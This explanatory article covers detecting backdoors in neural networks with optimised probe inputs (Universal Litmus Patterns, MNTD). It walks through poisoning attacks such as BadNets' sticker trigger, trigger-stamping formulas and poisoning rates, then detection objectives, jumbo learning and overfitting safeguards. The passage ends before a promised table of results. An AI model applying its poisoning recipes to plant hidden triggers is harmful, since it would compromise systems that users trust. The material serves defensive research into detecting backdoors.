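# Trigger-agnostic probe inputs for detecting backdoors in neural networks

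## What is a backdoored network, and why test it without knowing the trigger?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the network works as its user expects. Many authors also call a backdoor a trojan. The word "backdoor" comes from computer security, and *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares the trigger to a password that nobody else knows, which may let an attacker into an operating system. In a face-recognition system, for example, a certain pair of reading glasses could make the system identify anyone who wears them as the chief executive.

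Trigger-agnostic probe inputs are a way to test a network for backdoors without searching for the trigger. The tester optimises a few synthetic inputs once, on a large collection of networks with and without backdoors. The tester then feeds those same inputs to any suspect network and judges from its outputs whether it resembles the backdoored networks or the clean ones. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) introduces probe images for image classifiers. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector of this kind, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), and applies it to images, speech, tabular data and text.

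### How poisoning plants a backdoor

The standard example of a backdoored network comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which started from a detector that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of stop-sign training images, labelled the copies "speed limit" and added them to the training set. Training could otherwise go on much as before. The network learned to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign, while also learning the ordinary rules. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

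Tampering with the training data in this way is poisoning, and the result is a poisoned model. A clean model is one in which nobody has planted a backdoor. The stamping step has a simple formula. For an image $x$, a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$, the image with the trigger is

$$\hat{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a patch of 5×5 pixels on an image of 32×32, the mask is 1 at 25 positions and 0 at the other 999. The attacker gives $\hat{x}$ the label of the target class, the class that the network is to name whenever the trigger is present.

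An attacker does not need many such images. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues succeeded when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set. On face recognition, Chen and colleagues achieved a success rate above 90% with about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000. They assumed the attacker knew neither the network's architecture nor the rest of its training data.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the false label, but papers calculate it differently, so their figures are not always directly comparable. Kolouri and colleagues give the ratio of poisoned to clean images, so their default of 50% means one poisoned image for every two clean ones, or a third of the total. Xu and colleagues add stamped copies to the dataset and give the number of copies as a proportion of the original data. Other researchers replace clean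 images instead of adding to them.

An attacker who holds the finished network can also plant a backdoor by editing its weights directly, which leaves no poisoned dataset to find. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that does this to a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds.

### Why clean test data does not expose it

The obvious way to check a network from a stranger is to measure its accuracy on the user's own images. Gu and colleagues assumed that the user would do this and reject any network below a target accuracy. Their clean sign detector averaged 90.0% on ordinary signs. The version with the yellow-square backdoor averaged 89.3%, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. With a picture of a flower as the trigger, accuracy on ordinary signs was 90.2%, slightly above the clean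 network's.

Training the backdoor on a third trigger, a picture of a bomb, did lower accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 76.3%. But a user could recognise this loss only by comparing the detector with an honestly trained one, and a user who had that would hardly need the backdoored detector. Recognising handwritten digits is an easier task, and the backdoor had almost no effect on accuracy there. When the attack turned one chosen digit into another, the error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the clean network's, and sometimes below it.

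A test set measures performance on ordinary inputs, which do not contain the trigger. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that availability poisoning, which aims to ruin a model, degrades it on all samples, so the usual performance metrics reveal it, whereas backdoor poisoning changes the answers only on a small set of samples that the attacker has picked. Trying patches one after another is also unlikely to find the trigger, because a 5×5 patch in pure black and white can take $2^{25}$ forms, about 33.5 million, even before counting colours and positions.

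### Kinds of trigger, kinds of attack

The trigger need not be a sticker. Four families recur in the literature:

- A patch replaces a small block of pixels, as the yellow square does.
- A blended trigger is a faint picture or noise pattern mixed into the whole image. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty drawing.
- A warped trigger adds no content and slightly bends the image instead. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, found that human inspectors took such images for clean ones 38.6% of the time, against 8.7% at most for four older kinds of trigger.
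- An input-specific trigger is different for every image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a second network to generate the triggers, in such a way that a trigger made for one image generally has no effect on another.

Xu and colleagues cover the first two families with one formula, by adding a transparency $\alpha$ to the stamping step:

$$\hat{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \big((1 - \alpha)\,p + \alpha x\big)$$

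With a small mask and $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives a patch. With a mask that is 1 everywhere and $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 0.95, the range they used for their blended attacks, the pattern supplies between 5% and 20% of every pixel. A warp does not fit the formula because it moves pixels rather than mixing in a fixed pattern. An input-specific trigger fits only if the pattern changes with each image. To optimise probe inputs, the defender has to make poisoned models, and a recipe for random patches and blends will not produce models with warps or input-specific triggers.

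Attacks also differ in which inputs the trigger affects and which class the network assigns to them. In a source-specific attack, the trigger works on only one class. For example, the sticker makes the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but doesn't affect warning signs. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger makes the network assign inputs from every class to the same target class. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own wrong answer, usually the next class in the list, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5.

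Papers name these attacks inconsistently. Gu and colleagues' "single target attack" makes the network misclassify one digit as one other digit, so it is source-specific, while Xu and colleagues use the same phrase for all-to-one attacks. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), on another backdoor detector, calls the source-specific case a "partial backdoor". The distinction matters because a network with a source-specific backdoor must respond to the trigger in combination with features of the source class, not to the trigger alone. Kolouri and colleagues trained all their poisoned models on source-specific attacks. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on all-to-one attacks and kept all-to-all attacks for a later test, so the two sets of results do not describe quite the same problem.

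### What the defender has to work with

The defender in this literature has a finished network from a third party, such as a company that trained it to order or a public repository. Kolouri and colleagues assume that the defender has no access to the poisoned training data and does not know the trigger or the target class. Xu and colleagues also assume that the defender can only submit inputs to the network and read its outputs. Their examples of such a defender are the operator of a model marketplace who wants to vet the models on sale, and a customer without the data or computing power to train a good model.

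The defender still needs clean and poisoned models on which to optimise the probe inputs, and those models must perform the same task as the suspect network. Kolouri and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks for each of several datasets. Xu and colleagues gave the defender a small clean dataset, typically 2% of the standard training set, while the attacker had 50%. They trained 4,096 networks on the defender's data, half of them poisoned with random triggers. The defender therefore does not need to know the attacker's trigger, but does have to invent triggers and hope that their effects are similar enough to the real one's.

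There are three things one could inspect for a backdoor: the training dataset, each single input as it arrives, or the network as a whole. Probe inputs belong to the last kind. Xu and colleagues argue that it is the most widely applicable:

- Inspecting the dataset requires having it, and reveals nothing if the attacker edited the weights.
- Inspecting inputs works after deployment, for instance by overlaying other images on a suspicious one and checking whether the prediction stays suspiciously fixed. The user pays for that check on every input for as long as the network is in service.
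- Inspecting the model happens once, before deployment.

The argument is fair for a marketplace, but a one-off verdict on the whole model has a drawback, because a probe test returns a score without identifying the trigger. Trigger inversion, which searches each suspect model for an input change that would act as a trigger, at least produces a candidate.

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, also concentrated on inspecting models after training, because organisations often acquire models whose training they never saw. The programme's test team built 19,264 networks for its competitions, roughly half of them with trojans, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). It also reports that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild, and that most public cases are academic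 demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. Nearly everything known about detectors therefore comes from backdoors that researchers planted, and real attackers might choose different ones.

### A network as a data point

The central idea is to treat each network as a single data point, describe it by its outputs on a few fixed inputs, and classify that description. Networks are hard to compare directly by their weights because, as Kolouri and colleagues note, they may differ in depth, number of neurons and activation functions. But all networks for the same task accept the same kind of input and return one score per class. These raw scores, before the network turns them into probabilities, are its logits. Ten fixed images yield 100 logits from a ten-class network and 430 from a network that classifies 43 kinds of traffic sign. A second, much smaller classifier, the meta-classifier, takes this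 list of numbers as input, much as an image classifier takes pixel values, and can learn from many labelled examples to tell poisoned models from clean ones. Clean and poisoned models respond alike to most inputs, so both groups optimise the inputs together with the meta-classifier.

Xu and colleagues call the general approach meta neural analysis. Researchers first used it to infer other hidden properties of a network, such as its architecture or facts about its training data, and later to detect backdoors.

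The meta-classifier outputs a score, and the usual measure of its quality is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold, but a defender still has to choose one. Kolouri and colleagues poisoned about half of their models, but Xu and colleagues note that most models on offer in practice are benign. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of clean models raises about twenty false alarms for every backdoored model.

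Some of those alarms may point to real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues found that networks can develop trigger-like weaknesses without any attacker, by learning shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. A model with such a weakness still counts as clean here because nobody planted it, but an attacker could exploit it much like a planted backdoor.

A tester feeds a probe input to a network like any other input and needs to see only the output. Probe inputs are unrelated to linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Linear probes therefore require access to the inside of the network. Yu and colleagues use "probe" in a third sense, for random vectors that they feed directly into a network's final layers, bypassing the part that processes the image.

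## How are the probe inputs optimised?

The defender has a large collection of networks, each labelled clean or poisoned, and adjusts the pixels of a few images until a meta-classifier can recover the labels from the networks' outputs on those images. The defender trains the meta-classifier at the same time. Unlike in ordinary training, the networks' weights stay fixed, and only the images and the meta-classifier change.

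### The objective

Kolouri and colleagues treat the problem as a single minimisation. For each training model $n$, pooling combines the outputs on all the patterns into one vector:

$$v_n = g\big(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)\big)$$

The optimisation then looks for the patterns $z_1,\dots,z_M$ and the meta-classifier $h$ that make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(h(v_n),\,c_n\big) + \lambda\,\big(R(z_1)+\dots+R(z_M)\big)$$

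The symbols have these meanings:

- $f_1,\dots,f_N$ are the training models. $f_n(z)$ stands for the logits of model $n$ on image $z$, a list of $K$ numbers if the task has $K$ classes.
- $c_n$ is the known label of model $n$: 1 for poisoned, 0 for clean.
- $z_1,\dots,z_M$ are the patterns, the ULPs themselves. Each has the size of an ordinary input image. The experiments used 1, 5 or 10 of them.
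- $g$ is the pooling operator, which combines the $M$ lists of logits into one vector.
- $h$ is the meta-classifier. It takes the pooled vector and returns the probability that the model has a backdoor. In the experiments it is a softmax classifier, which computes one weighted sum of its inputs for "clean" and another for "poisoned", then converts the two sums into probabilities.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The experiments used cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that $h$ gives to the correct label. A confident right answer costs almost nothing, an even guess costs 0.69, and a confident wrong answer costs far more.
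- $R$ is a penalty on rough patterns (total variation), and $\lambda$ sets its weight against the loss.

The optimisation changes only the patterns and the meta-classifier, so the weights of the training models stay fixed. The defender uses the trigger and the target class to make the poisoned models, but neither appears in the formula. The only label the optimisation uses for each network is whether it is poisoned.

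Most of the adjustable numbers are in the patterns. Ten colour patterns of 32×32 pixels have 30,720 values (3,072 each), while a softmax classifier that reads 100 logits has 200 weights and two offsets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Kolouri and colleagues fitted all of these to fewer than 1,000 networks. With so many more unknowns than examples, the patterns could in principle fit peculiarities of the training models. The smoothness penalty and the random dropout of units in the training models are meant to counter this.

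### One training step

The ULP paper gives no step count, learning rate or starting values. The fullest account of the procedure is in a patent on the method, *System and method for detecting backdoor attacks in convolutional neural networks* (2023). The procedure starts from $M$ random images and a random classifier, then repeats these steps:

1. Feed each of the $M$ patterns to a training model and record the logits.
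2. Pool the logits into one vector.
3. Apply the classifier to the vector to get a probability that the model is poisoned.
4. Compare that probability with the model's known label and compute the loss.
5. Propagate the loss backwards to find how it would change with each weight of the classifier and each pixel of the patterns, and move all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it.

The loop ends when the patterns and the classifier have converged.

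The last step uses the same machinery as ordinary training, with a different destination. Suppose that pooling simply joins the logits end to end. The two-class softmax then amounts to a sigmoid, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, applied to a single score:

$$s_n = b + \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m^{\top} f_n(z_m), \qquad p_n = \sigma(s_n)$$

Here $w_m$ holds the $K$ weights that the classifier gives to the logits from pattern $m$, and $b$ is an offset. Leaving the penalty aside, the gradient of the loss on model $n$ with respect to pattern $m$ is

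$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_n}{\partial z_m} = (p_n - c_n)\; J_n(z_m)^{\top}\, w_m$$

The factor $p_n - c_n$ is the classifier's error. It is negative for a poisoned model that scores too low, positive for a clean model that scores too high, and close to zero for a model that the classifier already gets right. The weights $w_m$ determine which logits should rise or fall to correct the error. The matrix $J_n(z_m)$ contains the derivatives of the model's $K$ logits with respect to every pixel of the pattern. Multiplying by it carries the correction back through the frozen model to the pixels.

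Under this formula, the patterns receive no gradient if the classifier's weights all start at zero, until those weights change. If two patterns start identical, with identical weights, they also receive identical gradients and remain identical. Random starting values avoid both problems.

The full gradient is the sum of these terms over all training models. A pixel change that raises the score of one poisoned model but also raises the scores of many clean ones mostly cancels out. The changes that remain help across the collection, which is why a single set of patterns can work on networks outside it. One full pass is fairly computationally intensive, since 1,000 training models and ten patterns require 10,000 forward and backward runs.

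### A worked example

In a small example, a single probe has three pixels, $z = (z_1, z_2, z_3)$, all starting at 0, and each network returns one score instead of a list of logits. Two clean models both return $z_1$. One poisoned model returns $z_1 + 3z_2$ and the other returns $z_1 + 3z_3$. Each poisoned model behaves like a clean one except for a strong extra response to one pixel, which differs between the two. The classifier is fixed as the sigmoid of the score, and there is no penalty.

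At the start every score is 0, so every model gets a probability of 0.5. The error $p_n - c_n$ is +0.5 for each clean model and −0.5 for each poisoned one. The gradients of the summed cross-entropy are then:

- for $z_1$, to which all four models respond equally, $0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$;
- for $z_2$, to which only the first poisoned model responds, $-0.5 \times 3 = -1.5$;
- for $z_3$, to which only the second poisoned model responds, also $-1.5$.

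A step of size 0.2 against the gradient leaves $z_1$ at 0 and raises $z_2$ and $z_3$ to 0.3. Both poisoned models now score $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$, which the sigmoid maps to 0.71, while the clean models remain at 0.50. A second step gives the last row of the table.

| Steps taken | $z_1$ | $z_2$ and $z_3$ | Probability for clean models | Probability for poisoned models | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
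| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 2.07 |
| 2 | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 1.77 |

The pixel that all the models share, $z_1$, does not change until the second step. By then the errors on the poisoned models have shrunk and no longer balance the errors on the clean models, so lowering $z_1$ reduces the loss.

The probe ends up with both sensitive pixels raised, so one image exposes two models that have different triggers. But a third poisoned model that responded only to a fourth pixel, which no training model uses, would score the same as a clean one, because the optimisation would have left that pixel at 0. In this toy example, a probe detects only what the training triggers cover. Real networks are not linear, so $J_n$ changes as the pattern changes, and a trigger in one place may affect the response to inputs elsewhere. Experiments are needed to find out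 how far detection then extends beyond the training triggers.

### Concatenation, maximum or average

Kolouri and colleagues tried three pooling operators. For a task with ten classes and ten patterns, they produce vectors of different lengths:

- Concatenation joins the lists end to end, which gives $K \times M = 100$ numbers.
- Maximum pooling keeps, for each class, the highest logit that any pattern produced: $\max_m f_n(z_m)_k$. This gives 10 numbers.
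- Average pooling takes the mean logit for each class, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m f_n(z_m)_k$, which also gives 10 numbers.

Averaging the responses or taking their maximum gives a shorter vector than concatenating them, but the result doesn't show which pattern produced which response. For example, if one model gives class 3 a logit of 5 on the first pattern and −1 on the second, and another model does the reverse, both have an average of 2 and a maximum of 5, so only concatenation distinguishes them.

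With a softmax classifier, average pooling is a special case of concatenation in which the classifier must use the same weights for every pattern. Concatenation can therefore fit the training models at least as well as averaging, though the additional weights might not help on new models. In the experiments, concatenation matched or outperformed both maximum and average pooling, and Kolouri and colleagues used it for their main results.

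Concatenation produces long vectors. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, ten patterns give 2,000 numbers per network, as many as the networks Kolouri and colleagues trained for that experiment. The patent therefore recommends concatenation only with a limit: it was best when the number of patterns was not large. Its inventors speculate that maximum or average pooling might do better with many patterns, but they give no experiment to test this.

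### How MNTD tunes its queries

Xu and colleagues developed nearly the same procedure for MNTD. They call the probe inputs queries and use ten of them. The outputs of a model on all the queries, joined end to end, form its representation, and a meta-classifier turns the representation into a score. The objective is

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_k,\;\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\mathrm{META}(f_i(x_1)\,\|\,\cdots\,\|\,f_i(x_k);\,\theta),\; b_i\big)$$

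where $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the queries, $\|$ joins lists, $\theta$ is the set of weights of the meta-classifier and $b_i$ is the label of training model $i$. The loss is again cross-entropy.

MNTD's meta-classifier has two fully connected layers instead of one, so it can use combinations of outputs. For instance, a high score for class 3 on one query could count as evidence of a backdoor only if class 3 also scores high on another query, whereas the linear classifier for ULPs can only add up separate pieces of evidence. MNTD also has no smoothness penalty. Each query starts as random values from a Gaussian distribution. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, then optimises the queries and the meta-classifier's weights together, with a learning rate of 0.001. Performance was not sensitive to the number of queries.

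A simpler scheme keeps the random queries fixed, computes every training model's outputs once and trains only the meta-classifier. Xu and colleagues found that this works reasonably well, but that tuned queries work better. They compare query tuning to feature engineering, in which an analyst looks for the measurements that best separate two groups.

They also built a version for a defender who has no poisoned training models at all. This one-class version trains on clean models only:

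$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_k,\;\theta,\;\rho}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_2(\theta) + \frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\ \rho - \mathrm{META}_i\big) - \rho$$

$\mathrm{META}_i$ is the score of clean model $i$, and $\rho$ is a threshold. The first term keeps the meta-classifier's weights small, the middle term penalises every clean model that scores below the threshold, and the last term pushes the threshold up. The constant $\nu$ controls the strength of the penalty. At test time, a model is suspect if its score differs from those of the clean models.

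Tuning the queries without poisoned models spares the defender from inventing triggers, but the results ranged from nearly perfect on electricity-meter data to worse than chance on some other tasks. Xu and colleagues do not explain why. One plausible reason is that the objective, which includes no poisoned models, does not favour queries on which clean and poisoned models would differ. The tuned queries may therefore give every network a high score, clean or poisoned.

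### Jumbo learning

The main version of MNTD does use poisoned training models. Xu and colleagues call their way of making them jumbo learning: define a broad family of attacks and draw a fresh one at random for each model. One attack changes a training example $x$ with correct label $y$ as follows:

$$\mathcal{I}(x, y) = (\hat{x},\; y_t)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the input stamped with pattern $p$, using mask $m$ and transparency $\alpha$, and $y_t$ is the target class. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, stamping a pattern value of 1 onto a pixel of value 0.2 inside the mask gives $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.52$.

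To make one poisoned training model, the defender does the following:

1. Draw a mask, a pattern, a transparency, a target class and a proportion $r$ at random.
2. Pick a share $r$ of the examples in the small clean dataset.
3. Apply $\mathcal{I}$ to each of them.
4. Add the stamped copies to the dataset, leaving the originals in place.
5. Train a network on the enlarged dataset.

The defender repeats this 2,048 times. The defender also trains 2,048 clean models on the unaltered dataset, varying only their random initial weights, and uses a further 256 models of each kind for validation.

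For images, the pattern's pixels are uniformly random between 0 and 1, and all classes are equally likely as the target. In 20% of the draws, the trigger covers the whole image, with the same range of transparency as the attacker's blended triggers. In the rest, the trigger is a square of between 2×2 and 5×5 pixels at a random position. A quarter of those squares are opaque, and the others have a transparency between 0.5 and 0.8. Of the 2,048 poisoned models, about 410 have a faint pattern over the whole image, about 410 have an opaque patch and about 1,230 have a see-through patch. The attacker's patches in the main tests were always opaque, so only about a fifth of the poisoned training models have the same kind of trigger as those attacks. The defender's draws also excluded any exact setting that the attacker had used.

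The proportion $r$ lies between 0.05 and 0.5. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, the defender's 2% is 1,200 images, so a poisoned training model gets between 60 and 600 stamped copies. These copies are added to the originals, so they make up between 5% and 33% of the enlarged dataset.

The same method applies to other kinds of data if the mask selects something other than pixels. In one-second speech clips, the mask selects a stretch of 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, and in household electricity records, one to five consecutive hours. Text needs a different method because words are not continuous values.

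Models trained on so little data are often inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, the defender's clean models reached 39.3% accuracy, compared with 61.3% for the attacker's, but the meta-classifier trained on them still separated the attacker's clean and poisoned models well. The defender's models apparently do not need to be as accurate as the suspect network, as long as a backdoor affects the outputs of both in similar ways.

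Kolouri and colleagues used a much narrower range of triggers. They made 20 patches of 5×5 pixels and reserved some of them for testing. They got variety from the classes instead, training ten poisoned models on MNIST for each of the 90 possible pairs of source and target class, 900 in all.

Xu and colleagues propose adding new kinds of attack to the family as they appear, to handle backdoors that the formula does not cover. This only helps with attacks of a kind that somebody has already described.

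Nearly all the computing time goes into training the models. On MNIST, each took about 12 seconds to train on one graphics card, so 4,096 of them took almost 14 hours. Tuning the queries and the meta-classifier together took 125 seconds, less than 0.3% of the total. A defender who has the models can therefore redo the tuning quickly, for example from a different random start.

### Gradients in training, outputs only at test time

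Tuning MNTD's queries requires gradients, and computing them requires the weights of every network involved. Xu and colleagues point out that the defender has these weights because it trained the networks. Once the queries are final, MNTD needs no more gradients, only the outputs of the suspect network, which is called black-box access.

Inspecting a suspect network with ULPs requires only its inputs and outputs, but optimising the ULPs as the patent describes requires propagating the loss back through each training model. Kolouri and colleagues' statement that ULPs require only the input-output relationship of the training models therefore holds only for inspection. A defender whose labelled models were accessible only through an online service could not run the optimisation directly. They could estimate gradients from outputs alone, by changing the input slightly and measuring the effect.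 *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) notes that this takes thousands to millions of queries for a related task, making one image that fools a network.

The patent's system labels a suspect network "poisoned" or "clean" and displays the classifier's probability as its confidence. That figure is too high where backdoors are rare, because the classifier was trained on a collection in which about half the networks were poisoned. If one network in a thousand has a backdoor, a 99% probability of poisoning that is accurate for the balanced collection falls to about 9%.

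The form of the output also matters. The classifier for ULPs takes logits, while Xu and colleagues assume that the tester sees a probability for each class. A classifier trained on one form cannot simply take the other. Some services return even less, perhaps only the most likely label. Oh and colleagues measured how much information is lost with less detailed outputs, though they were predicting facts about a network's design and training rather than detecting backdoors. At least with ordinary images as queries, a ranking of the classes kept most of the information and the top label alone kept very little. Using 100 such images, their classifier averaged 73.4% accuracy from full class probabilities, 69.7% from the ranking and 39.5% from the top label, where chance is 34.9%.

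### Earlier and later work

Oh and colleagues introduced the joint tuning of queries and classifier, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to use a network's answers to infer hidden facts about it, such as its type of activation function, number of layers, training optimiser and amount of training data. They trained 10,000 digit classifiers with varied designs, which took 40 days on one graphics card, and discarded those with an accuracy below 98%. They then combined some of the remaining networks into ensembles, which brought the total to 11,282 models, and used 5,000 of these for training and 1,000 for testing.

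Of the three methods Oh and colleagues compared for inferring hidden facts about a network, one sends it a fixed set of ordinary digit images and trains a classifier on the outputs. Another optimises a single image so that the network's output directly indicates the hidden fact, with no separate classifier. For example, they optimised an image so that digit classifiers with a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, would label it 1 and classifiers without such a layer would label it 0. On new networks, the image correctly identified whether the layer was present 94.8% of the time. They note that optimising the image is the same problem as training a digit classifier, except that the input changes instead of the network and the loss is computed over networks instead of images.

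The remaining method combines the two, and its objective is essentially the one that later appeared in ULPs and MNTD. It jointly optimises many images and a classifier that takes the model's outputs on all of them as input. Two small differences are that the classifier predicts twelve attributes instead of one, and that pixels must stay between 0 and 1, whereas ULPs use a smoothness penalty. The training schedule is also more conservative for the sake of stability, since every change to the images also changes the classifier's input. The classifier first trains alone for 200 epochs (passes over the training models) with fixed images. For the next 200 epochs, training alternates between the images and the classifier, switching every 50 epochs.

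With 100 queries each, the optimised images raised the average accuracy from 73.4% to 80.1%. The gain was largest for details of the design, such as the size of the convolution filters, where accuracy rose from 84.6% to 97.7%. Part of the average gain may come from a difference in the outputs used, because the results list class probabilities for the fixed images and a "score" for the optimised ones. The choice of ordinary images for the fixed queries made little difference.

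Kolouri and colleagues name a different inspiration, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), and the conference version of their paper does not cite Oh and colleagues. *Universal adversarial perturbations* showed that, for a given image classifier, a single, almost invisible change can be added to most natural images to make the classifier mislabel them. The same change also works well against other networks. ULPs keep the idea of one fixed pattern that works across many networks. But a ULP is an entire image rather than a change to a natural one, it need not be faint, and it is meant to draw out a response that a classifier can use.

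The approach has since spread beyond backdoors to weight-space learning, which treats trained networks as data and predicts their properties. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) starts with a simple baseline that adjusts the probes' values directly and reads the responses with a small classifier. The paper compares probing to analysing an unknown computer program by running it, which is more common than reading its binary code. Some of the paper's test networks each stored a single picture, and the task was to identify the digit or item of clothing it showed.

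*What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) also trains the probes and classifier jointly, and gives a reason for using responses rather than raw weights. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weight matrices but not the function the network computes. A classifier that takes weights as input has to learn to ignore such reorderings, which don't affect a classifier that takes outputs.

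There is some evidence that probing helps when the networks differ in design, as models from unknown sources do. In *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), probe-based methods clearly outperformed weight-based methods on networks with varying architectures. The paper's own method, which also uses responses from the hidden layers, usually did better than one that uses only the final output. Using hidden-layer responses to detect backdoors would require access to the suspect network's internals, which MNTD does not need.

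## What do constraints on the patterns do, and is optimisation needed?

Probe images have far more pixel values than there are training models to fit them to. On CIFAR-10, Kolouri and colleagues had 38 pixel values per training network. On Tiny-ImageNet, ten 64×64 patterns contain 122,880 values, and there were only 2,000 networks, including those for testing. MNTD has more training models, but its ten CIFAR-10 queries still have 7.5 values per model.

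### How free pixels overfit

Two networks trained on the same clean data from different random starting weights respond slightly differently to individual pixels. A probe with enough free pixels can magnify these differences. Suppose that, for an input with pixel values $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$, one clean network returns $z_1 + 0.1z_2$ and another returns $z_1 + 0.1z_3$. The probe $(0, 10, -10)$ then gets a score of 1 from the first network and −1 from the second. If the first were a poisoned training model and the second a clean one, this probe would appear to detect the backdoor perfectly, even though the difference came from the starting weights. Its score on a new network would depend on that network's own random starting weights.

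For linear networks, some pattern will separate the training models perfectly if there are at least as many pixels as networks and no network's list of pixel sensitivities is a linear combination of the others'. Under those conditions, every possible set of scores has a pattern that produces it, including scores that separate networks labelled "clean" and "poisoned" by coin toss. Real networks are not linear, and the optimisation may stop before it finds such a pattern. Still, perfect separation of the training models is weak evidence that a probe detects backdoors, and a proper test requires networks outside the training collection.

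### Total variation

The probe in the example relies on large, opposite values in neighbouring pixels. Kolouri and colleagues penalise this kind of pattern through its total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(z) = \sum_{i,j} \Big( |z_{i+1,j} - z_{i,j}| + |z_{i,j+1} - z_{i,j}| \Big)$$

For a colour image, the sum also runs over the three colour channels. In a single row of pixels, only the differences along the row count:

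- The row (0, 0.3, 0.3, 0) has a total variation of 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6.
- The row (0, 0.3, 0, 0.3) has a total variation of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9.

Both rows have the same total brightness, but the penalty is lower when the bright pixels are next to each other. The accidental probe $(0, 10, -10)$ has a total variation of 30.

During optimisation, the penalty pushes hardest on isolated spikes. If a pixel is brighter than all four of its neighbours, dimming it slightly reduces all four differences, so the penalty falls by $4\lambda$ per unit of brightness. The spike remains only if it reduces the classification loss faster than that. The penalty doesn't push on a pixel on a steady slope, because dimming it increases one difference as much as it reduces another. The number of pixel values stays the same, but neighbouring pixels tend to change together, so the pattern has less freedom in practice.

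A strong penalty would suppress some of the fine detail that distinguishes one trigger from another, along with the accidental speckle, because fine detail increases total variation. On a black background, a solid white square of 5×5 pixels has a total variation of 20, one for each pixel edge around its border. The same 25 white pixels would total 100 if they were scattered with no two touching. A 5×5 patch whose pixels are black or white at random averages 30 with only half as many white pixels, which is three times the solid square's total variation per white pixel. The triggers in the MNIST experiment were black-and-white patches too. If $\lambda$ were large enough, the patterns would become uniform, since a uniform image has a total variation of zero. Kolouri and colleagues do not report the value of $\lambda$ they used.

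### Dropout on the training models

The other safeguard varies the networks instead of restricting the images. People often shift, rotate or flip training pictures at random so that an image classifier learns to ignore such changes. To get a similar effect with a dataset of networks, Kolouri and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units on each pass.

A training model therefore responds slightly differently each time the optimisation uses it, but its label stays the same. A pattern that separates the models through the quirks of one unit fails whenever that unit is off, so the optimisation favours patterns whose effect spreads over many units. In the example above, switching a unit off would amount to deleting the term $0.1z_2$ on some passes.

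Kolouri and colleagues hoped that dropout would make the patterns insensitive to differences in architecture, and potentially to differences between triggers. The first effect seems more plausible than the second, although switching off units only makes a network narrower for one pass, without changing its depth or the way its layers connect. Dropout also cannot add a backdoor with a new trigger, because every thinned version of a poisoned model comes from the same poisoned training data.

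Kolouri and colleagues report no run without the smoothness penalty and none without dropout, so their results do not show whether either safeguard helps, or by how much. MNTD, which has no smoothness penalty, provides indirect evidence. Xu and colleagues found that it gave good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with as few as 128 clean and 128 poisoned training models, although more models improved it further. Free pixels evidently do not always overfit badly, even when they greatly outnumber the training models. But MNTD's training triggers were much more varied than those for ULPs, and that variety may have protected against overfitting.

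### Random noise instead of optimised patterns

If overfitting is such a risk, a defender might do as well without optimising the images. Kolouri and colleagues tested this with noise images, in which each colour channel of each pixel is a random integer from 0 to 255. They fed these images to the training models, concatenated the logits as before and trained the same kind of softmax classifier on them. The table gives the AUC on networks with new triggers.

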